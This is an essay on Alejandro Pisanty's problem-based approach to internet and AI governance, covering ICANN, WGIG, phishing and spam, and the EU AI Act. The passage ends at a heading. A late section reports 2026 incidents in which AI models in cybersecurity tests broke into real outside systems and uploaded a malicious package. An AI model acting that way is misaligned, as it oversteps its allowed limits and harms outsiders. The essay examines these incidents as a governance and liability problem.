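# Alejandro Pisanty's problem-based approach to governing the internet and AI

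## Pisanty and the dispute over who should govern the internet

Alejandro Pisanty is a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) who has spent much of his career in the organisations that coordinate the internet. He argues that governing a technology should start with identifying a specific, bounded problem, and only then asking which actors can solve it and in what body they can act together. "Problem-based approach" is a descriptive label for this method rather than his own term. The method grew out of a long dispute over whether a single international authority should run the internet, and he has since applied it to proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI).

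Through his public roles, Pisanty was a party to several of the disputes he describes. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names, internet addresses and technical parameters worldwide, describes him in a biographical note as a full professor in UNAM's School of Chemistry and a former head of its academic computing services. He sat on ICANN's board until June 2007, according to the Internet Society's *Alejandro Pisanty*. He was also a trustee of the Internet Society, an association that promotes the internet and supports its standards engineers, and chaired its Mexican chapter from 1998 to 2017, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Alejandro Pisanty*. The report by the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), a United Nations panel known as WGIG, lists him among the panel's forty members as vice-chairman of ICANN's board.

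In *Gobernanza de Internet y los principios multistakeholder de la Cumbre Mundial*, published under both his surnames in the Revista Mexicana de Política Exterior in 2007, Pisanty Baruch defined governance broadly, as the set of mechanisms, agreements and structures through which a social group coordinates its action. This includes the formal structures of government, but also elementary rules for living together and international agreements on the environment, a field in which campaigning organisations identified the damage before governments did. His first two examples of internet governance are not headed by a state, so reading "governance" as a synonym for "government" would misrepresent his view.

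### What needs central coordination

The internet is a network of networks. A university, firm or household joins it by linking to a willing network that is already connected and by following common technical standards for the traffic between them. The engineers who were building the technology wrote those standards themselves, in an open group that became the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

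Participants in the IETF speak as individuals rather than for their employers, and do much of their work by e-mail. They settle questions by "rough consensus and running code", which means general agreement among those involved and working programs that demonstrate the idea, preferably from more than one maker. They publish the results for free in a series of documents called Requests for Comments. No law requires manufacturers to follow these. As Pisanty explains in his chapter of the United Nations ICT Task Force's *Reforming Internet Governance* (2005), a book by members of WGIG and its secretariat, a standard spreads if it works and otherwise goes unused. The IETF has never incorporated, so the Internet Society serves as its legal umbrella and protects the standards from private appropriation.

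Most of the internet can do without a centre if it has common standards, but Pisanty names three exceptions. One is protocol parameters, which are values that the standards leave open and that everyone must be able to look up in the same place. The protocol that carries web pages, for example, connects to a computer at port 80, and two competing lists of port numbers would soon stop machines from communicating. Another is the numerical addresses that identify devices, such as 132.248.10.1. Five regional registries hand these out sparingly and in contiguous blocks, because scattered addresses would enlarge the tables used to route data across the network.

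The remaining exception is the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed database that links names such as unam.mx to numerical addresses. No single table lists every name. The operator of .mx records only the names directly beneath it, and Mexico's foreign ministry manages its own name, sre.gob.mx, two levels down. The dispute among the world's governments was over the root, a small file at the top of the system with one entry for each top-level domain, such as .com or .mx. It had fewer than three hundred entries when Pisanty wrote in 2007.

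### From Jon Postel to ICANN

For years one researcher at the University of Southern California, Jon Postel, looked after these records. He created the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) to register addresses, parameters and top-level domains, and he personally chose who would run each country's domain. According to Pisanty, Postel's authority came at first from being a good engineer who served his community. It later rested formally on contracts between his laboratory and the US government. By the mid-1990s domain names had become valuable and speculators were registering other people's trademarks as names. Both Postel and the Clinton administration wanted to hand over a job that could bring them lawsuits.

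The government's first plan, the Green Paper, would have moved the work to a private organisation within the United States. After an international outcry, it issued a second, the White Paper of 1998, which called for an internationally constituted body and set four conditions: stability of the internet, competition in the market for names, bottom-up coordination by the private sector, and representation for the various interests and ordinary users. The term "private sector" has caused trouble ever since, because in American usage it can include universities, charities and civil society, but in Latin America and continental Europe, as Pisanty points out, people understand it to mean only "business".

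ICANN met the conditions. Its structure includes places for the companies that sell names, trademark owners, internet service providers, engineers, and commercial and non-commercial users. Governments advise it through their own committee but have no vote on its decisions. An arrangement in which companies, civil society, technical experts and governments all take part in deciding is called multistakeholder governance. But the United States still had some control. ICANN was based in California and subject to American law, and the US Department of Commerce had to authorise any change to the root file before it could take effect.

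The new arrangement also shut out a rival, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. Pisanty gives several reasons why the ITU was unsuited to the task, a view he describes as common in the industry and clearly shares. The ITU had repeatedly failed to produce workable standards for connecting different kinds of networks fast enough to keep up with the technology, and its OSI and X.25 families of standards lost out to the internet's. States make its final decisions and meet in full assembly every four years. Its membership also largely leaves out the people who matter most on the internet, those who make content, software and services, often in firms that start small.

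The failure of OSI and X.25 is good evidence about writing standards but weaker evidence about keeping a register, which is most of what IANA did. The other two points describe how an intergovernmental organisation works, and a government that thinks states should decide public policy would count the same features as merits. So the case against the ITU depends partly on a prior view about who should decide. Pisanty also argues on technical grounds that addresses cannot be under purely national control, because they must be allocated sparingly and routing tables must stay compact. He recalls that engineers rejected a proposal by Houlin Zhao, a senior ITU official, to reserve part of the new address space for national allocation.

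### The World Summit and its working group

The ITU organised the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on spreading the benefits of information technology, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Internet governance unexpectedly came to dominate it. According to Pisanty, delegates could not agree on freedom of expression or on who would pay to extend the networks to poorer countries, so the tension moved to a subject on which it was easier to draw political sides. Markus Kummer, the Swiss official who mediated in Geneva, recalls in the United Nations ICT Task Force volume that the debate was polarised and very abstract. One side wanted the private sector to lead and the other wanted cooperation between governments. Both spoke constantly of "public policy", but nobody was willing or able to spell out what it meant. The people who ran the internet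 were not allowed into the room.

The concrete grievance was that one government, the United States, authorised changes to the root zone file, on which every country's domain depended. Pisanty did not defend this arrangement. He wrote in 2005 that there was wide agreement that the US role was unacceptable in the long run, but no consensus on what should replace it. He also believed that the complaint served as cover for others, including China's displeasure that Taiwan's domain, .tw, was administered separately. According to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, the US government declared shortly before WGIG published its findings that it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file.

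The Geneva summit postponed the dispute by asking the UN Secretary-General to form WGIG, which would define internet governance, identify the public policy issues and clarify who was responsible for what. Its members came from governments, business and civil society, and took part as individuals on an equal footing from November 2004 to June 2005. Nitin Desai, who chaired the group, attributes its success largely to the months its members spent analysing the problem before anyone discussed recommendations. For instance, they went through each step in changing the root zone file until they had isolated the one in dispute, the authorisation. Desai writes that agreeing on how things worked was often enough to settle how they should work. This approach clearly resembles Pisanty's method, although he draws his from the history of the IETF and ICANN, and one can only guess whether the months in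 WGIG shaped it.

The Working Group on Internet Governance defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, each in its own role, in developing and applying common principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The group's *Background Report* (2005), a longer companion document, explains that the definition was meant to describe internet governance as it is, rather than as the members wished it to be, and to stay neutral about who governs in any given case. The group settled the scope of the term by including security, development and the uses of the internet, although some had wanted to confine it to names and addresses. The definition left open how much weight each party should have. Pisanty regards this as the central question of the whole dispute, since some governments continued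 to claim a role that would in practice cancel everyone else's.

In 2007 Pisanty credited the Working Group on Internet Governance with a list of 40 issues. That figure doesn't match the group's report, which sorts the issues into four areas and identifies 13 as priorities, including the root, the cost of international connections, spam, privacy and multilingualism. The figure may come from a working list. Don MacLean, another member, recalls that the first meeting produced 46 items, about 30 of them distinct. Pisanty's argument requires only that the issues were numerous and varied, and the report supports this. The members found that existing organisations were already responsible for some issues, such as technical standards and trade, but they could not yet say what kind of global cooperation others, such as cybercrime, required.

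Pisanty also wrote in 2005 that the report had dismissed the ITU as failing the summit's principles, conceding only that it was democratic in the sense of one vote per country. The consensus report has no such passage and mentions the ITU only in passing. The group's assessments of individual organisations against the summit's criteria are in the *Background Report*, and not every member agreed with every word of that document.

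On institutions the group offered four models:

- A Global Internet Council, made up of governments and anchored in the UN, would take over the functions of the US Department of Commerce. ICANN would answer to it, and business and civil society would advise.
- No new oversight body would be necessary, though ICANN's governmental committee might need a stronger role.
- An International Internet Council, again led by governments, would handle policy issues that touch national interests, especially those within ICANN's field.
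- Three new or reformed bodies would divide the work: a government-led policy council, an internationalised ICANN led by the private sector under the oversight of that council, and a forum for discussion among equals.

Pisanty says that the group never reached consensus on any of these. Desai confirms that no single view emerged and that the members chose to set out options for the summit. In their unanimous report, however, they agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role and recommended a new forum, open to all parties, for discussing any internet issue.

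Pisanty had doubts about that last recommendation even though his name was on the report. In his chapter, written between the report and the Tunis meeting, he remarked that the internet had never lacked for discussion, and he preferred many specialised forums, each made up of people with a stake in the issue. He asked readers to imagine choosing the programme committee for a single session on spam. The conveners would want seats, and so would the OECD, which is the rich countries' economic organisation, developing countries because they are not in the OECD, the direct-marketing industry, the ITU and the International Chamber of Commerce. Even then, nobody would have made sure that the committee included a real expert. The warning is fair, but it does not fully address the group's reason for wanting the forum. Developing countries had trouble making themselves heard across so many scattered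 and expensive bodies. Pisanty acknowledged this concern and said that it needed deeper study.

### The outcome in Tunis

The negotiators in Tunis agreed only at the last minute. They asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which would discuss policy but take no binding decisions. The forum first met in Athens from 30 October to 2 November 2006 (IGF Secretariat, *Background Report*, 2006). ICANN kept its functions, and the United States kept control of the root. Pisanty reads the result as recognition that ICANN, which the agreements never mention by name, had matured, and that it would be very hard to find or build one organisation to handle every issue in internet governance.

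That is an interpretation, and a deadlock between the two camps could have produced much the same agreement, since a deadlock leaves existing bodies in place even if no one is persuaded of their merits. Later opinion gives him some support. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) credit the summit with avoiding a global treaty and central rule-making, though they also report persistent criticism that so much dialogue has had few tangible results.

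The American role that had caused the dispute ended on 1 October 2016, when ICANN's contract with the Department of Commerce for the IANA functions expired (ICANN 2016). The UN renewed the IGF's mandate in 2010 and 2015, and made it a permanent UN forum in December 2025 in the outcome document of the summit's twenty-year review, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

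## How the method works: the problem, the actors, the responsible body

Pisanty's method has three steps: define one specific problem, find the actors who have the means to solve it, then find or build the responsible body, meaning the organisation, network or authority in which they can act together. The steps and the label "problem-based approach" are reconstructions, since in his texts from 2007 to 2021 he mostly reasons from cases and does not list steps. He came close to naming the method in a 2020 article on the COVID-19 pandemic, where he asked whether global cooperation on health could arise as it had for internet governance, in a form that was "decentralised, oriented to problem-solving, and diverse enough".

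Pisanty starts with the problem, because nobody can tell who is competent to deal with it until someone has described it. Anyone who chooses the body first has to fit every later problem to the members and powers that body happens to have.

### Isolating the problem

In April 2014, shortly before NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance, subscribers to a mailing list were arguing about what the term "internet governance" covered, including whether it extended to the American tapping of Angela Merkel's mobile phone. One participant, George Sadowsky, complained that people brought such problems as if to a single complaint window, when there were hundreds. He suggested asking first, "whose problem is this?"

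In *Ambiguity is the enemy of the Internet governance debate*, Pisanty (2014) also argued that when people lump many issues together as "internet governance", they lose sight of what the internet contributes to each. Phone tapping, for example, comes under the rules for telephony. Phishing "is but fraud", in which someone poses as a bank or another trusted party to trick people into handing over passwords or payment details. He recalled giving the same explanation in 2000 to authorities who were setting up a cyber-police force, and thought it had helped them focus their efforts.

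His other example was the online sale of images of child sexual abuse. The victim, the perpetrator and the evidence of the abuse may all be within reach of one local police force, so prosecuting the crime does not require a new global body. This reasoning holds for the abuse but less well for the sale, which can cross borders. Pisanty allowed for this by listing amplification, the crossing of jurisdictions and concealment as what the internet adds to such crimes.

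He later expanded that list into the 6F framework, partly in discussions with Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols. The instruction is to "remove the Internet" from an issue until only the underlying human conduct is left, and then to record what the internet changes under six headings. One can also work in the other direction, from a familiar offline conduct to its likely online form. Pisanty, in *Principles and effects of the Internet*, a set of slides, applied the framework to phishing, in which the underlying conduct is fraud by impersonation:

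- Mass scaling. An activity can grow from isolated acts to hundreds of millions of them. A swindler who once managed perhaps fifty attempts a day can now make an enormous number every minute.
- Identity and anonymity. The internet's basic layer has no strict identity checks and leaves that job to the services built on top of it. Phishers steal the credentials by which people prove who they are, while staying hard to identify themselves.
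- Transjurisdictional effects. Criminals work across several borders and hide where the law cannot reach them.
- Barrier lowering. More people can take up an activity. Anyone can start phishing, assemble a gang and find a place in the wider criminal economy. AI is lowering this barrier further, according to dotmagazine (2026), because it can mass-produce convincing fraudulent content.
- Friction reduction. Each action takes less effort and fewer steps. The fraud works because the victim can click instantly.
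- Memory and forgetting. Digital records can last indefinitely or disappear. Archived information helps the phisher prepare the deception and traces can vanish, but a slip that stays on record can help investigators catch the culprit.

Barrier lowering, which lets more people take up an activity at all, is easily confused with friction reduction, which makes each act take less effort. Pisanty also applies the framework beyond harms, to Wikipedia, where the underlying conduct is collaboration on an encyclopaedia, and to books and libraries.

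The method allows different parts of a problem to have different remedies. In his pandemic article, Pisanty separated disinformation from the speed at which it spread. Gullibility and poor education have to be dealt with at the source, but a social network can reintroduce some friction by showing a notice that gives readers a moment to think. He conceded that such notices had not stopped the spread. The same reasoning applied to phishing would leave fraud to criminal law, its cross-border element to agreements between police forces, and users' instant clicks to warnings in mail programs and browsers.

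The subtraction has limits. A swindle that succeeds once in a hundred thousand attempts would never be profitable door to door but may be by e-mail, so the internet makes some new frauds possible as well as enlarging old ones. Pisanty partly acknowledges this when he says that the internet's contribution may justify a heavier penalty in some jurisdictions. Other problems, such as who assigns port numbers, would not exist without the internet. For technical matters like this, the first step has to be working out what must be the same everywhere, and the six headings are of little help.

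### Finding the actors and the body

Pisanty Baruch's 2007 article covers four problems, each with its own set of actors:

| Problem | Actors | Body or instrument | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making different networks work together | Engineers who build the technology, taking part as individuals | IETF | Voluntary technical standards |
| Keeping names, addresses and parameters unique | Registries, sellers of names, network operators, engineers, trademark owners, users; governments as advisers | ICANN | Policies backed by contracts |
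| Spam | Legislatures, courts, police, internet providers, software developers, users | OECD anti-spam toolkit | Measures that countries can adopt singly or by agreement |
| Phishing | Banks, security specialists, companies, researchers, those able to prosecute | Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) | Shared expertise and capacity |

His way of selecting actors is clearest in the phishing case. APWG brings together those who lose money to phishing or whose customers do, those who can supply technology to detect and block it, those who can prosecute it, and those whose research helps the others. They are included for what they can contribute or stand to lose, and they work together because none can deal with phishing alone. A forum on spam convened by the Internet Governance Forum reached the same conclusion about online security in general, which depends on technical standards, safer products,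 users' habits and government action.

APWG was founded in 2003 and now has more than 2,200 participating enterprises, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Membership is open to financial institutions, online retailers, internet providers, police, government agencies, treaty organisations and campaigning groups. Its clearinghouse sends members over two billion items of cybercrime data a month, which they use in security software, investigations and research. Pisanty sees it as a strength that APWG doesn't try to govern the internet.

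Spam was harder to assign to a responsible body. Pisanty thought that reducing it would take a combination of laws to define it and punish the criminal cases, filters to stop it before it uses up resources, economic measures to make it unprofitable, and education for senders and recipients. The OECD toolkit assigned such tasks to the parties involved. He believed these efforts could succeed only within an orderly structure, with defined responsibilities and some means of monitoring and correction.

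But he listed serious obstacles. Legal traditions differed, as did network operators' technical skills. The public resisted advice on protecting itself. Countries disagreed about personal data, and therefore about the trade in address lists that makes spam possible, and direct-marketing firms opposed restrictions. The measures would also do little while some countries remained safe havens for spammers. On this account, the problem was well described and the actors were listed, but no body was responsible for the whole problem, and each country could adopt the toolkit or ignore it.

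Some countries set up their own bodies to address spam. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which coordinates the country's internet policy, created a commission in 2004 to develop a national anti-spam strategy. This fits Pisanty's second and third steps well, although a national commission has no power over spam from abroad.

Pisanty argues that even a body that already works has difficulty taking on new topics such as spam and phishing, because it depends on a specific community, with rules and expertise suited to its subject. He cites the history of the IETF, whose engineers were in no position to take on matters beyond technical standards, so others had to create IANA, ICANN and the Internet Society. ICANN deliberately refuses frequent requests to act on harassment, electronic fraud, spam, phishing and piracy, because these are outside its mission and its founders did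 not design it to handle them. A body that accepted such requests would presumably need police, banks and courts among its members, and would have to judge the conduct of millions of people as well as keep a register.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because phishers often register deceptive domain names. Pisanty noted in 2007 that registries such as NIC México, which runs .mx, need policies that allow them to delete or disable such names. So the people who manage names are responsible for part of the phishing problem, though not for the fraud as a whole. ICANN has moved in this direction. According to dotmagazine, several years of coordinated work there have produced meaningful results on abuse, including an agreed definition, but there are limits to what ICANN's framework can do about online fraud. A problem can therefore have more than one responsible body, and Pisanty's three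 steps give little guidance on who should coordinate them.

### Distributed governance and the need for a centre

Repeating the three steps for many problems produces distributed governance, in which many bodies each handle one kind of problem and no single body has authority over them all. The Internet Society (2025) answers the question of who runs the internet with "no one by themselves, no single entity alone" (translated from the Spanish). The internet is still governed, since the IETF has procedures for agreeing on standards, ICANN has contracts, and a country's courts can convict a fraudster. In *Will there be life on 1net after IANA is globalized?*, Pisanty (2014) credits "loose coupling", the limited dependence of the parts on one another, with the internet's resilience against most known threats.

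How much structure a body needs depends on what it can do. The IGF and WGIG could only discuss and advise, whereas ICANN's decisions affect how the internet operates worldwide. Pisanty gives the example of creating new top-level domains. ICANN's staff consult the board and open a formal policy process, and the organisation's section for generic names then collects the views of the groups concerned. Trademark owners fear having to pursue infringements under every new ending. Non-commercial users want privacy, and they don't want applicants to need an expensive company. Existing registries may favour rules that protect their markets, while would-be competitors want the barriers removed. Engineers ask for safeguards against a registry going bankrupt. ICANN invites proposals only after a set of rules has broad support. It then accepts some and rejects others, and the losers may dispute the outcome.

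From this he derives the conditions for a body with operational power. It must be open to everyone with a stake in its decisions, work transparently and account for what it does. People must be able to challenge its decisions; ICANN, for example, provides complaint and redress procedures, dispute resolution and an ombudsman. The body needs moral and contractual authority over its participants. Pisanty cites SiteFinder, which used "wildcard" entries to answer requests for domain names that did not exist. By resolving that case, ICANN confirmed that it could prevent deceptive uses of the DNS. The body must also be unable to take decisions that contradict the basic design of the technology, since these could do catastrophic damage to the networks. It needs funding too. ICANN's comes from everyone who registers a domain name, and he thinks this gives ICANN a particular duty to be effective. Each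 part of the organisation should be reviewed every three years to check whether it is still useful and includes the right people.

These requirements are sensible, but they come largely from ICANN, and Pisanty sat on its board until the year he published them. They resemble a description of ICANN at its best, so ICANN's ability to meet them is weak evidence that they are the right ones. They are more useful as a test for other bodies, including any that might gain power over a different technology.

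Distributed governance can also include a central point where the problem requires one. The DNS root is the clearest case, because two conflicting versions could send the same name to different places. In his slides, Pisanty calls the root a potential Achilles heel of a system otherwise built on delegation, and says that engineers solved the problem through replication and anycast. Replication means keeping copies of the root data on many servers. Anycast lets many machines share one numerical address, so the network can direct each request to a nearby one. The internet therefore has one authoritative list but no single machine whose failure would bring it down. Replication and anycast fix the technical weakness, but they do not determine who may change the list, the question that divided governments at the World Summit.

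### The record on spam and phishing

Pisanty has been frank about poor results. In 2007 he called the OECD's work on spam "dramatically insufficient" and said a global agreement that would significantly reduce spam was a distant goal. He wrote that nobody had yet produced even that elaborate a solution for phishing. In 2020 he added that many internet-governance processes were "notoriously slow, complex, and uncertain", and asked whether people could improve on them before applying their lessons to health.

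Phishing and spam both persist. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks between April and June 2026, about 10 per cent more than in the previous three months. For 2025, APWG (2026) reported 3.8 million attacks, slightly above the 3.76 million of 2024. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* lists the first quarter of that year as the worst on record at the time, with 1,624,144 attacks. The latest quarterly figure is about a third lower. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, estimates from its own monitoring that spam made up 44.99 per cent of the world's e-mail in 2025.

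Such totals depend heavily on how people collect them. APWG counts each distinct phishing site reported as one "attack", however many customised links lead to it. Some reports never reach APWG because mail systems sometimes recognise a phishing message as harmful and stop the user from forwarding it. The number of e-mail campaigns reported to the group fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Some of that swing may reflect changes in reporting rather than in crime. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), which uses its own selection of feeds, gives 1,028,332 attacks for February to April 2026, drawn from 1,536,540 reports. The two totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

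A count of attacks also doesn't measure the damage they do. The Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on the Regulation and Mitigation of Unsolicited Communications* (2015) found that no single dataset could measure the scope of spam, and that a tiny campaign aimed at one organisation might hurt it more than mass advertising for counterfeit goods. Criminals can also change channels, so a fall in phishing by e-mail would mean little if the same gangs had moved to the telephone. One APWG member recorded a 40 per cent rise in phishing by text message between the first and second quarters of 2026.

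The figures indicate that more than twenty years of cooperation through APWG and similar groups have not brought phishing close to an end. They cannot show how much worse phishing would have been without that cooperation, or whether a central authority would have done better, because neither alternative has been tried. Evidence about particular measures would be more informative. Microsoft, for instance, reported that the phishing service Tycoon2FA changed its hosting and domain registration patterns after a disruption but recovered only part of its former capability. In Belgium, according to Digital Watch's *Technologies and Technical Measures to Address Online Harms* (2026), the public forwards tens of thousands of suspicious messages a day to a single address for analysis, and the country's Anti-Phishing Shield works through the DNS with the major internet providers, on an opt-out basis.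 Comparing losses before and after the shield's introduction would provide better evidence about the method than any global total.

The four cases suggest a pattern, although Pisanty does not describe it in these terms. In the two successes, standards and identifiers, nearly everyone gains by following the common rule. A manufacturer that ignores the internet's standards mostly cuts off its own customers. Spammers and phishers, by contrast, profit from breaking the rules, and a single safe haven can undo the work of many careful countries. The achievements of the IETF and ICANN are therefore good evidence that distributed governance can coordinate willing participants, but much weaker evidence that it can restrain unwilling ones.

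Vittorio Bertola, another former member of WGIG, made a similar objection about companies at the group's twentieth-anniversary reunion in June 2025. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025) records that Pisanty argued there that multistakeholder mechanisms are better at solving all internet-governance problems. Bertola answered that kind of optimism by citing businesses that made money by breaking the internet up into closed services, which nobody could prevent "because we had no stick". These firms were well known and easy to find, so the difficulty of tracing criminals does not explain the failure. Pisanty's three steps do allow for enforcement, since the actor able to solve a problem may be a court or a competition authority. But the responsible body could then be a government agency acting alone, which is hard to reconcile with what he told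 the reunion.

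## What the method says about AI laws, treaties and a UN agency

Pisanty was applying the method to AI by August 2023, when he joined a panel at UNAM on ChatGPT and the promises of AI. *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario* (Rueda, 2023) reports that he advised people to reach agreements on specific subjects "where there are problems to solve" (translated from the Spanish). He suggested looking separately at medical devices, publishing, creative work and political propaganda, and extending the existing agreements in each field. He wanted people to resist the urge to regulate everything and find out what was missing for each application.

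He developed the argument at two IGF sessions, in Riyadh in December 2024 and in Norway in June 2025, on what AI governance could learn from the internet. In the second, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), his advice came down to four questions:

1. Which branch of AI do you want to govern?
2. What does AI add to things we already know, and which existing rules can we apply or modify?
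3. What do you expect governance to achieve?
4. Who are the stakeholders, and why would they come to the table?

The fourth concerns companies' incentives. The other three, taken together with his Riyadh remarks, form an argument against general AI laws and a UN agency for AI. He did not present it as premises and a conclusion, so the order here is a reconstruction.

### One name for many technologies

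Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN* (2024) records Pisanty's warning in Riyadh that people hear "AI" and think of systems that turn a written request into text, images or video, though the term also covers molecular modelling and weather forecasting. He said the various kinds of AI serve three purposes: finding patterns in apparently chaotic information, finding exceptions in information that looks regular, and extrapolating. His basic explanation for chatbots' "hallucinations", or confident false statements, was that extrapolation is always risky when a model has been calibrated only to fill gaps between known points.

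His first premise is that a rule written for one branch of AI can damage another. A legislature that dislikes chatbots spreading misinformation might end up shutting its country out of advances in drug design. In 2025 he added that protein folding and credit-card fraud detection also need different treatment from chatbots.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known general AI law, and it draws the distinctions Pisanty asks for in two of his own examples. It bans a few practices, imposes duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, and leaves most other uses alone. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a university's protein-folding model. A drug company's commercial version would probably face few duties, since drug discovery is not on the list of high-risk uses.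 The list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes those that detect financial fraud.

He could still object that a law with so many categories is hard to put into practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives that objection some support. But the same amendment added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The EU dealt with this very specific and bounded problem inside a general law.

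General-purpose models are harder to fit under the first premise. The Act puts them in a separate category and requires their providers to document them and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce wider risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

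One such model can tutor a child, draft a legal letter and help a chemist write simulation code. A defect in it can reach many sectors at once, while a medical regulator sees only the medical uses. In Riyadh, Sandra Mahannan, a data analyst at an AI and robotics company, said regulation should concentrate on development because the quality of an AI system's answers depends heavily on the data its developers use.

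Pisanty's first question can accommodate this, because "general-purpose models" is a possible answer to it. In 2025 he mentioned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as something people might want to regulate. The premise is a good argument against imposing one set of duties on everything called AI, but a weak one against a general AI law that divides AI into categories, as the EU's does.

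### Human conduct and the rules that already exist

Pisanty's second premise is that people cause much of the harm blamed on AI, and that society already has rules for their conduct. As in the 6F framework, he separates the conduct from the technology. He said that misinformation goes back at least to the Babylonians, and that AI has added subtle and easy ways to spread it on a large scale. He would therefore look at the source of the misinformation and its creators' intentions, and teach users not to fall for it, before regulating the technology.

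For other harms he proposed extending existing rules. Governments already have purchasing rules that keep them from buying discriminatory or harmful systems, and many rules cover automated medical devices. AI changes the scale of the harm and adds uncertainty, but he thinks regulators know how to handle both. In Riyadh he also mentioned liability for commercial products and for officials who make bad purchases. He said that buying a social security system that discriminates in how it allocates money is as bad as buying cars that kill people because they have no airbags.

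The misinformation example works only where somebody means to deceive, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's hallucinations. Bias can also arise without anyone intending it. At the UNAM panel, the lawyer Pedro Salazar described an American tool for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and warned that AI can reproduce the biases of the penal systems whose records it learns from. In Riyadh, Pisanty raised the similar case of abandoned open-source software that becomes part of the internet's infrastructure while nobody repairs its defects. Product and purchasing rules suit these cases better than rules about conduct, because they can apply without proof of a bad motive. The premise is therefore strongest when it combines both kinds of rule.

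Extending an old rule within a sector, the kind of change Pisanty favours, can still require new legislation. A federal law required American carmakers to put airbags in every new car by the late 1990s. The EU's 1985 product liability directive left it unclear whether software was a product, so the EU replaced it with one that explicitly includes software. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

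Before Pisanty spoke in Riyadh, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change had raised a deeper difficulty. She wanted a framework of collective rights that does not always depend on whether a product harmed a particular person, though she would keep liability for such harm. She pointed to environmental law as a model and asked for public participation before decisions are made. She named three rights: to dignity and freedom from being misrecognised, to a meaningful part in shaping AI, and to a share in its gains for all countries. Product liability is poorly suited to collective harms. If AI-written text gradually made public debate less reliable, for instance, few individuals could prove a loss. A purchasing rule that required public consultation before a government buys a system would meet part of her demand, but Pisanty did not propose this.

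Wanda Muñoz, a member of a feminist AI research network, disagreed with him. He had cited a French paper that urged people to stop demonising AI, without becoming overconfident about it. She replied that the word "demonising" is often used against people who point out documented harms. She argued that, from a human rights perspective, avoiding discrimination means taking positive steps against the discrimination already present in data, policies and organisations. She had worked on a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, that consulted more than 200 people on five continents. Their most common demand was possibly for regulation that ensures accountability, remedy and reparation when AI leads to human rights violations.

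Much of this disagreement is about how well existing rules work. Pisanty relies on them, while Muñoz pointed to harms in employment, health insurance and social services, which many countries already regulate heavily. Her examples are good evidence that having a rule is not enough, but weaker evidence for a general AI law, which would also need to be enforced.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

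In 2026 a series of incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Pisanty is not known to have discussed them, so the test that follows extends his reasoning.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's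 *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Laws against hacking fit this case badly because they usually require a person to intend the access or know that it is unauthorised. Anthropic's testers wanted an attack on a practice target, and whoever misconfigured the test presumably did so by mistake. Product liability law fits little better, because the victims had not bought or used a defective product, and the new EU directive compensates individuals rather than companies.

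Negligence is a better fit, since an organisation ran a dangerous test without making sure it was isolated. An older English rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), makes people who keep a dangerous thing on their land liable if it escapes, even if they were not careless. A court would have to extend that rule considerably to cover software. At the 2025 IGF session, Andrew Campling, who works on internet standards, suggested basing AI governance on a duty of care and the precautionary principle, which favours acting before the evidence of harm is complete. Either would have applied before the tests began.

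The second premise is therefore partly correct. People ran an unsafe test, and courts could extend existing rules to cover that conduct. But the technology did more than amplify the conduct, because the models took steps that nobody had specified. None of the six headings in Pisanty's framework covers such steps.

Liability also works mainly after the damage is done. Preventing the next break-in requires standards for isolating tests and a body with the power to inspect those tests. A sectoral regulator is an unlikely candidate, because the danger arises in the laboratory, before there is a product to regulate.

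The AI Act may not cover the tests either. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue, however, that the law's research exemption applies to such tests. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so whether it covers them may depend on whether an accidental connection to the internet counts as real-world testing. Pisanty's first premise favours generous exemptions for research, but these incidents are a reason to limit them when the research itself can harm outsiders.

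### What governance should achieve

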